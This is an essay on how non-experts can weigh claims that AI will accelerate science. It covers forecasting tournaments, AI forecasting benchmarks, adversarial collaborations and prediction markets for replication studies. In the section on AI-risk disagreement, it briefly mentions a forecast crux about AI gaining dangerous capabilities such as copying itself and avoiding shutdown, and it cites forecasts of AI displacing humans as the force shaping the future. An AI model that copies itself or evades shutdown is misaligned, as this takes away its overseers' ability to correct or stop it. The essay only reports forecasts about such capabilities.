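The largest such test came from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast events such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

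IARPA's tournament used the Brier score, on which lower is better. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) calls it "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you exaggerate to 90%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The tournament added up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so its scores for yes/no questions are twice as large as these. On that scale, someone who gave even odds to everything in the second year would have scored 0.53, and the best forecaster scored 0.14, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

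At the end of each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. If their results had come from luck, only about 2% of them would have made the top 2% again. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* likewise found that their accuracy held up for two years, across hundreds of questions. Teamwork may explain part of this, because the project put the superforecasters into elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues found that teams beat people working alone. But it could hardly explain the whole gap between 2% and 70%.

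Mellers and colleagues also found that the strongest behavioural sign of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. A non-expert can look for this by asking someone making a claim what number they gave a year ago and what has changed it since.

Much of the project's success came from how it combined forecasts. It turned each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and raised the result to a power a that it estimated from past data:

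group odds = (geometric mean of individual odds)^a

Suppose three forecasters all say 70%, which is odds of 2.33. If we square those odds to get the group's forecast, they become 5.44, or a probability of 84%. This makes sense if the three relied on different evidence, since the group then knows more than any one member, but not if they all read the same press release. The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and its full method beat a simple average by as much as 60%.

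The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. To judge a figure like that, you need to know how often a simple rule would be right. On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 70% of questions resolve as "no", so always saying "no" there would be right about 70% of the time.

People often overstate this story as superforecasters beating experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, first credited "superforecasters" with one such win, then changed the wording to the project's "best-performing aggregation method". It also mentions a later tournament, CSET Foretell, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecasters" team's.

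### The tournament of 2022

IARPA's questions were mostly about geopolitics over months, whereas acceleration claims are about science over a decade or more. The best test of whether forecasting skill extends that far is the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (XPT). In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

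The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. So some kind of training or knowledge clearly helps, but which kind made little difference on these questions.

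The groups nearly tied, but forecasts about AI contained large errors. Four of the resolved questions were about AI's results on tests, and the table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition-style maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
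| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If you treat these as four yes/no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score (on the usual scale) is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. This scoring is harsh because it includes only events that happened. The four outcomes also share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they count as fewer than four separate misses. Even so, someone who deferred to the people with the best general records in 2022 would have done worse on AI than someone who asked the specialists.

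Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

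A non-expert therefore can't correct these forecasters by making all their predictions more optimistic by the same amount. Two subjects are too few to establish why the errors differ, but one plausible explanation is that a few companies can raise a test score with better software and more computing power, while hydrogen and carbon capture need thousands of tonnes of equipment, as well as sites and customers. Speeding up a science usually takes some computing and some physical infrastructure.

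The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That improvement is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so a non-expert gains more by combining many competent forecasts than by looking for the best group of forecasters. Individuals did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The medians beat the no-change rule only weakly and did not beat the trend rule.

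Acceleration claims predict that a trend will change, so a rule that extends the trend rejects all of them. The rule would score well because most such claims fail, but it would miss every one that came true. The XPT result is a good reason to start from the trend and require specific evidence for departing from it, but a rule of this kind can't identify the exceptions.

The organisers also checked whether people who did well on the short-run questions held different views about the long run. The correlations with forecasts of risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The accurate forecasters' views of the century varied like everyone else's, so a non-expert could not simply adopt a view they shared. The test could easily have missed a modest correlation, because it used 38 questions and a group of similarly skilled people. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick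 Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Scoring companies and their leaders

Most people who make acceleration claims have never entered a tournament. A non-expert can still build a record for them, and the work is clerical:

- Fix the list before looking at outcomes. It should include every dated prediction from, say, five years of a chief executive's interviews and shareholder letters, including the dull ones.
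- Write resolution criteria from the words the person used at the time.
- Convert words into probabilities by a rule chosen in advance. "Will" might count as 90%. "Could" gets no score, and it is worth noting how many of the claims say "could".
- Compare the Brier score with that of someone who always bets on no change by the stated date.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, listed 12 forecasts in August 2026, of which five had settled. The forecast that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 had come true. The site marked the other four as misses: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. If all five speakers were 90% confident, their average Brier score is 0.65. Someone who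 gave every claim a 10% chance would have scored 0.17.

Those numbers are little help in judging any one speaker, because they cover only five claims from several people. The site also says that it logs the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average and so more likely to fail. The verdict can also depend on wording. Amodei's forecast about code, for example, could be judged differently depending on whether he meant all the world's code or the code at companies like his. Counting before every claim is settled biases a tally in the forecasters' favor, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true today but can't fail until 2030.

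Looking only at survivors distorts the count even more. People who study today's leading AI companies will find leaders who made bold bets and won. Others bet just as boldly on a different technology, or on AI ten years too early, and few people interview them now. As with the 31 lucky coin-tossers, the solution is to start from everyone who made predictions at the time, including companies that have since closed.

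People often treat money as better evidence than words. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If the system made many separate bets, the gain was probably due to skill rather than luck. But the founder said he couldn't repeat it, because his system had already taken the easy profits. The profit shows that the system could find mispriced bets on short-run events, but predicting when biology will speed up is a quite different task.

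A stake in a company is weaker evidence than a run of winning bets. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a venture with a 10% chance of returning $20 billion. The expected return is $2 billion, so the investment is reasonable even though the investor thinks it will probably fail. The stake shows only that the investor doesn't think the claim is hopeless. It also gives the investor a reason to persuade other people, since confident predictions help a company that needs to raise more money.

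A fairly compiled record of someone's predictions may still cover the wrong subject. Correctly predicting how fast language models would improve is no evidence of knowing how fast laboratories and clinical trials can move.

### Deferring to an AI forecaster

AI systems are easier to score than chief executives because they can answer hundreds of questions a month. Their forecasts have also improved quickly. In 2024 the best language models forecast only about as well as the median member of the public, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the ForecastBench test. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Forecasters and experts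 had expected this to take longer. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Two forecasters can be statistically "indistinguishable" and still differ in accuracy. For the Google DeepMind system the p-value was 0.14, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, raises stronger objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems that answer different questions two years later. The institute acknowledges that this comparison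 gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also notes that on questions taken from prediction markets, the AI systems can see the market price. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (August 2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none had, including the superforecasters' median.

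Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, so when the professionals gave the correct answer 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26, or 59.8% against 60%. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse (−12.08) than the ten best, which is another reason to choose forecasters by their records before combining their forecasts.

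For ordinary questions about the next few months, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, and far more cheaply. de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with people like him, but has since changed his mind. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and five minutes later received an estimate of 7%. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%.

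Those three answers agree closely, but nobody can check them until 2040. Part of the first system's explanation was that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Its forecast is therefore little help to someone asking whether AI will speed up medicine, because it seems to have assumed that the answer is no.

Acceleration claims, including Amodei's, are often conditional too, and a legislator wants to know what will happen if Congress funds a programme and what will happen if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. He adds that both human and AI forecasters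 keep underestimating AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year.

The most direct test of AI forecasts about science is CUSP, a benchmark from May 2026. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. They asked six models whether a result would appear by a certain date, when it would appear, which of several approaches would work, and how the model would solve the problem itself.

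One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain kind of opioid-receptor drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worse effects on breathing and the heart. They did, but GPT-5.4 had said no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely. The model also said yes to an altered version of the claim that was false. Across all such questions, the models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, no better than chance. Yet when asked to pick the approach that worked, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A non-expert could easily read a well-informed account of how a breakthrough might work and take it as evidence that the breakthrough was coming.

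The coin-toss result may be partly a product of the test, though. GPT-5.4 did no better on results published before its training data ended, which it could have known, so the questions may be too narrow to measure foresight well. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Wu and colleagues found that the models expected results later than they came, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. But the set includes only results that had appeared by March 2026, which leaves out attempts that took longer or failed. A forecaster who was right on average about everything scientists were attempting would also look too pessimistic on this set. A test that included goals scientists announced and then missed would be more useful to a legislator.

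## Having opponents design the test together

Nobody has a long record of scored predictions about whether AI will speed up chemistry. A non-expert who asks is likely to find two camps of chemists with similar credentials and opposite views. The most useful thing the camps can offer is a test that both accept before anyone knows the result. Once each camp has written down what it expects, an outsider only has to find out the result.

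Both camps have to state their predictions before the test is run. Suppose one camp gives a certain result an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. If that result occurs, an outsider who had thought the two camps equally likely to be right should now think there is an 80% chance that the first camp is right. If the camps comment only afterwards, both will probably say that the result fits their views, and the outsider learns nothing.

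Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, named this kind of study adversarial collaboration in the 1980s. He hit on it while settling a scientific feud with his colleague and wife, Anne Treisman, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). He was frustrated, *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* explains, with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. The procedure has five steps:

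1. State the disagreement. The opponents write down a claim that one side accepts and the other rejects, in words both would use. Some disputes end here, because the two sides were using one word for different things.
2. Find a crux, meaning a question whose answer would move the two sides' views closer together.
3. Fix the predictions and the analysis. Each side says what it expects and which results would count against it, and both agree on the measurements and statistics before anyone collects data.
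4. Appoint a neutral party, who settles arguments about the design and often analyses the data. One such arbiter told Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, that she had analysed the results without knowing which experimental condition was which.
5. Publish whatever happens, jointly, with room for each side to give its own reading.

### Two theories of consciousness

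The most elaborate study of this kind tested theories of consciousness. These theories have nothing to do with AI, but the study shows how the method works when the opponents are eminent and the subject is hard. The field needed such a study, since a survey of more than 400 consciousness experiments found that you could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone.

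In March 2018, 14 researchers met in Seattle to plan a contest between two theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene defended the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when a network including the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to other regions. Giulio Tononi defended integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who backed neither theory, led the project, called Cogitate. The published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), sorted the possible results for each main prediction into positive ones, negative ones, and negative ones that might only reflect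 the limits of the method.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols. Each image appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they saw a rare target. The targets were sometimes pictures and sometimes symbols, so the researchers could separate the brain activity involved in seeing an image from that involved in doing a task with it. They measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people, magnetic fields in 102, and electrical activity in 34 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. For the first two groups, the team used a third of the data to settle the analysis, registered it, and then ran it on the rest.

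| Question | Workspace side's prediction | Integrated information side's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | The prefrontal cortex must be included | The back of the brain, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing | Both regions revealed the type of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays up? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | A first burst but no second; some lasting activity at the back |
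| Which regions synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise faces and objects, briefly | Early visual areas and the recognition areas, throughout | No lasting synchrony at the back; brief prefrontal links, but only on an exploratory measure |

The missing second burst was the most damaging result for the workspace side. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts, though the same analysis could detect the pattern and found it at ten electrodes elsewhere. The most damaging result for the other side was the missing synchrony, but that evidence was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas.

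The theories' defenders were not supposed to collect or analyse the data, and they mostly kept to that. But the project's web page, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a leader of one of the sites that collected electrode recordings. Other people analysed those recordings.

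Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict. They had agreed in advance how to judge each prediction and which predictions mattered more, but they had no formula for combining the evidence into one score, and said the field urgently needs one. A newer collaboration on consciousness, called Intrepid, has tried to fix this by registering every prediction for a single statistical comparison, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*.

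Kahneman had warned the project leaders that opponents don't change their minds. When they face an awkward result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points". At the public presentation in June 2023, Boly suggested that limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene later suggested that there was no second burst because the participants' minds had wandered.

The dispute then got worse. Hakwan Lau, a referee for *Nature* with a theory of his own, wrote that the project did not meaningfully test the theories. The New York Times (2025) reported that he then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. A reply from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, objects that everyone in the study saw every image clearly, so it could not test the theory's central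 claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That is true of this experiment, but Dehaene had endorsed the design, and the collaborators had planned a second experiment, with a distracting video game, to make that comparison.

Several theories share the predictions the team tested, which I think most neutral readers would agree is a more serious criticism. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that such a test can count against a kind of prediction but can't single out one theory. Tests of AI have the same problem. If an AI-guided laboratory with robots beats a team of chemists without them, the advantage may come from the robots rather than the AI.

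### What would change your mind about AI risk?

The second case is closer to an acceleration claim, because the participants disagreed about a distant future. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters had differed widely on the risk from AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why. Eleven were "concerned" experts, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters.

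At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to outside events, specifically the attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

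The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and the institute scored these in two ways. The first score measures how much one person would learn from the answer. Take a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance, and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant would drop to 6.2%, and if not, rise to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The standard measure of uncertainty about a yes/no question is its entropy:

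H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The participant's uncertainty is 0.562 now and would average 0.533 after they learned the answer. The crux would therefore remove about 5% of it, while learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. For a skeptic who puts the probability at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41% depending on the answer, the crux would remove about 9%. At least half the people in each group had a crux roughly this good.

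The second score measures how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people. One of the best cruxes on this score was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Doing much better is hard for a mathematical reason. A person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts they expect to hold after learning the answer. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, the average gap between them afterwards can't be smaller than it is now. So a crux closes a gap, on average, only if the two sides expect different answers and at least one would move a good deal. Most events that would shock the skeptics were ones that both groups thought unlikely before 2030, or that the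 concerned group already took for granted.

The study did clarify what the groups disagreed about. Both thought that AI better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks would probably arrive by 2100 (medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes.

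### What a test in chemistry would look like

Two camps of chemists could apply the method to a claim that AI will speed up their work, once they had made the claim specific. They might agree to test whether an AI system lets chemists make new inorganic solids, the class of material used in most battery electrodes, several times faster than a skilled team can without it.

Each camp first proposes 50 target compounds that nobody has reported making, then strikes out any on the other's list that look rigged. A neutral chemist picks 60 of the remaining compounds at random, and two teams have six months to make as many of them as they can.

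McGreivy found that many AI results in physics rest on weak comparisons, so the sceptics choose the team that works without AI, to make the comparison as strong as possible. Both teams get the same budget, databases and robots, so any difference in their results comes from the AI or the people.

Both teams send their products, under code numbers, to an independent laboratory. The organisers add some known compounds and some failed mixtures to check that the laboratory can tell them apart. The camps agree beforehand on how pure a sample must be and which measurements of its structure and composition will establish what it is.

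They also have to define "new", a word at the centre of the dispute over the robotic A-Lab's results. A compound could count as new if it appears in no agreed database or published paper on the day the test begins, and its structure isn't just a known one with similar atoms shuffled around. The neutral chemist rules on borderline compounds without knowing which team made them.

The camps then have to commit to predictions. Suppose both expect the comparison team to make about 12 of the 60 targets. The optimists predict that the AI team will make about 36, and the sceptics about 18. They agree that 30 or more will count for the optimists, 24 or fewer for the sceptics, and anything between for neither. They also write a rule for moving these thresholds if the comparison team does much better or worse than expected. If one camp is right about the AI team's success rate, the other will win by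 chance less than one time in a hundred. With only ten targets and a dividing line at five, it would win by chance about one time in six.

This tests a step speed-up, and a legislator cares more about the field. So the camps should also say what the result would do to their views on a larger claim, such as that AI will at least double the number of new solids reaching commercial use each year by 2035. The answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

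| | Optimists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doubling by 2035, as seen today | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the AI team makes 30 or more | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of doubling if it does | 75% | 30% |
| Chance of doubling if it doesn't | 25% | 5% |

The camps are 50 points apart today. They would be 45 points apart if the AI team succeeded and 20 points apart if it failed. Using the midpoint of their forecasts, a 45% chance of success, the expected gap is 31 points, so the test would close more than a third of the gap on average. This is far better than the best cruxes on AI risk, partly because I chose convenient numbers, but also because the two camps really might expect different results from a six-month experiment.

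The sceptics might instead say that the AI team will probably win but that this hardly matters, because making the compound takes only 30% of the time in a typical project. The 30% figure would then be the main thing to test. Each camp could predict the figure, and the neutral chemist could then measure it from the records of, say, 20 finished industrial projects, which would be much cheaper than the experiment.

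### Why it is rare, and what outsiders get from it

The obvious objection is that few people will take part. Both sides have to be willing, and larger projects need a lot of money, as *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* points out. Cogitate took seven years from the first meeting to the paper in *Nature*. People who suspect that their theory will fail also have the most reason to refuse. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent members of a camp when its leading figures decline. Governments pay for much of the research, so they could also make part of a large grant for AI in chemistry conditional on such a test. If an AI company declined, a legislator could fairly ask why, though the company might have good reasons, such as cost.

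AI also changes faster than most things scientists study, so the tested system may be obsolete when the results come out. A win for the AI team would still be informative, because later systems will probably do at least as well, but a loss would soon be out of date. The camps should therefore keep some targets in reserve and run the test again on a newer system, which would take less work because they have already agreed on the rules.

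It is harder to stop a side from reinterpreting the results. Isch and colleagues surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that someone's beliefs had changed, a quarter reported no change, and the rest called it complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. These scholars had all finished such a project, so the general picture may be worse. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again. A side that explains away a result after signing a prediction has to do so in public, and the explanation often contains a new prediction. For example, if electrodes were too sparse to detect the synchrony, denser recordings should find it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

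The objection about time is strongest for claims about whole fields. Neither a six-month experiment nor any other crux that resolves soon can show what chemistry will look like in 2035. Opponents may also be tempted to choose an easy test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from the Intrepid project, warns that a test on which every side can make a prediction may be about something peripheral. Asking for numbers like those in the invented table is a partial remedy, since the result of a peripheral test would barely change either camp's views.

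The test is useful even if neither camp changes its mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best to hope for from a successful collaboration is "that other people may change their minds", and those people can include non-experts. In the invented forecasts above, the optimists gave the AI team a 70% chance of success and the sceptics gave it 20%. A legislator who began undecided between the two camps should therefore put 78% on the optimists' being the better guides if the team succeeds, and 27% if it fails.

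Designing the test together is useful even before the experiment starts. If the optimists say they would expect a doubling by 2035 whether the AI team made 40 compounds or none, their confidence isn't based on laboratory results, and the legislator can ask what it is based on instead.

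## Letting people bet on the outcome

An adversarial collaboration fails if one side refuses to take part, but a prediction market needs only a question with resolution criteria and people who disagree about the answer. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract sells for 32 cents, the traders as a group give the event about a 32% chance.

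The economist Robin Hanson proposed running science partly on such bets. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990, published in a journal in 1995), he complained that universities reward people for telling a good story that other insiders like, and do too little for those who turn out to be right. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who argued in 1915 that continents drift. Geologists called this impossible, and most accepted it only in the 1960s, long after Wegener's death. With a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, which would have meant claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who thought the idea impossible would have had to bet against him, not just ridicule him, to bring the market's estimate below 20%.

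In Hanson's other example, which concerns bluffing, a food company wants to discredit good evidence that its peanut butter is dangerous. Normally it can pay for rival studies until the public gives up. But to hold down the market price of a bet that the peanut butter is dangerous, it would have to keep spending money, with no obvious limit, while its own employees could profit by quietly betting against it. Likewise, if a company promises an AI-designed antibiotic by 2030 and a contract on that outcome sells for 10 cents, a legislator can ask why the company isn't buying.

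Hanson also argued that a market should forecast at least as well as any other public method, because traders could easily profit by copying a better one. Researchers have since tested that claim on scientific questions.

### How a price forms

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers, but an obscure scientific question may have neither on a given day. To solve this, Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a program that will always trade, at a price that depends on what it has already sold. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps track of one quantity:

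C = b · ln(sum of exp(q_i/b))

Here q_i is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of "yes" is exp(q_yes/b) divided by the sum of exp(q_i/b) over all outcomes.

Suppose b = 100 and nobody has traded. Then C = 100 · ln 2 = 69.3, and the price of "yes" is 0.50. A chemist buys 50 "yes" shares, which raises C to 97.4. The chemist pays the difference, about $28, and the price rises to 0.62. If the event happens, the shares pay $50 and the chemist makes $22. If not, the chemist loses the $28. The average price was 56 cents a share, so the purchase makes sense only if the chemist thinks the event has more than a 56% chance of happening.

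The chemist does best by buying until the price equals their own probability. If they believe the chance is 70%, they should buy 85 shares for $51 and can expect to make about $8. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% but wants the price to show 90% has to spend $161 and should expect to lose $51. If the chance really is 50%, the next trader who pushes the price back down to 50% can expect to gain the same $51.

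The sponsor's choice of b sets how much money it takes to move the price. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.62 takes less than $3 when b is 10 and about $2,800 when b is 10,000. The sponsor can lose at most b · ln 2 on a yes/no question that starts at 50%, which is $69 when b is 100 and about $6,900 when b is 10,000. This loss subsidizes people who bring information, and a ministry could pay it on any question it cared about.

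### Betting on which findings will hold up

The best evidence about betting markets in science comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants. Replications suit betting because results usually arrive within months and the rule for success is simple. The new result must be statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, gave psychologists $100 each to bet on studies that other teams were about to repeat. Psychologists working on a replication could not bet on it. The final price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of 41 studies (71%). In a survey before the market opened, the traders' average answer was right for 23 of 40 (58%). When the researchers gave more weight to traders who rated themselves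 as more expert, the survey was right half the time.

Three similar projects followed. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled all four, covering 103 findings. The last column below shows how often someone would have been right by always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever was right more often.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Same answer every time |
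|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (markets in 2012 and 2014) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories (2018) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The fourth project produced the most enthusiasm. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues reported it in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). A colleague of Hanson's wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) that the answer to the question in Hanson's title was now known to be yes. But on the project's 21 findings, the survey was right just as often as the market.

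Over all 103 findings, the market's seven-point lead could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Its prices missed the outcomes by 0.38 on average, against 0.42 for the survey. That gap is too consistent to be luck, but it is a small gain for the trouble of running a market. Betting also did not remove the traders' optimism, since the average price was 63% and only 49% of the findings replicated. Nearly all the mistakes came from overrating findings. Of the 72 findings priced above 50%, 25 failed to replicate, while only three of the 31 priced below 50% replicated.

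Gordon and colleagues also report that original findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and those with higher p-values 28% of the time. Someone using only the p-value, who bet that the first group would replicate and the second would not, would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. In the traders' defence, that cut-off became widely known only around 2018, after most of these markets had closed.

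Newer projects have not widened the gap between markets and surveys. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that prices and surveys were each right about 18 of 28 classic studies. Their Brier scores were 0.22 and 0.24 respectively, barely better than always saying 50%. The researchers doubt that the small gain from markets is worth the cost. They also note that participants in all these projects took the survey first, knowing they would soon be betting, which may have made them take it more seriously.

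A much larger project asked for forecasts on 3,000 papers. One team ran markets, and another, at the University of Melbourne, used structured group discussion in the style of the IDEA protocol. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. The two methods tied on a measure of how well they ranked the findings. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts, so the discussion groups could actually be more accurate than the markets.

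Prices can still be useful for deciding what to test. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists bet on 41 experiments, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two picked at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. A ministry with a budget to check a few dozen AI results could use prices to choose which ones, though the survey again ranked the studies nearly as well as the prices did.

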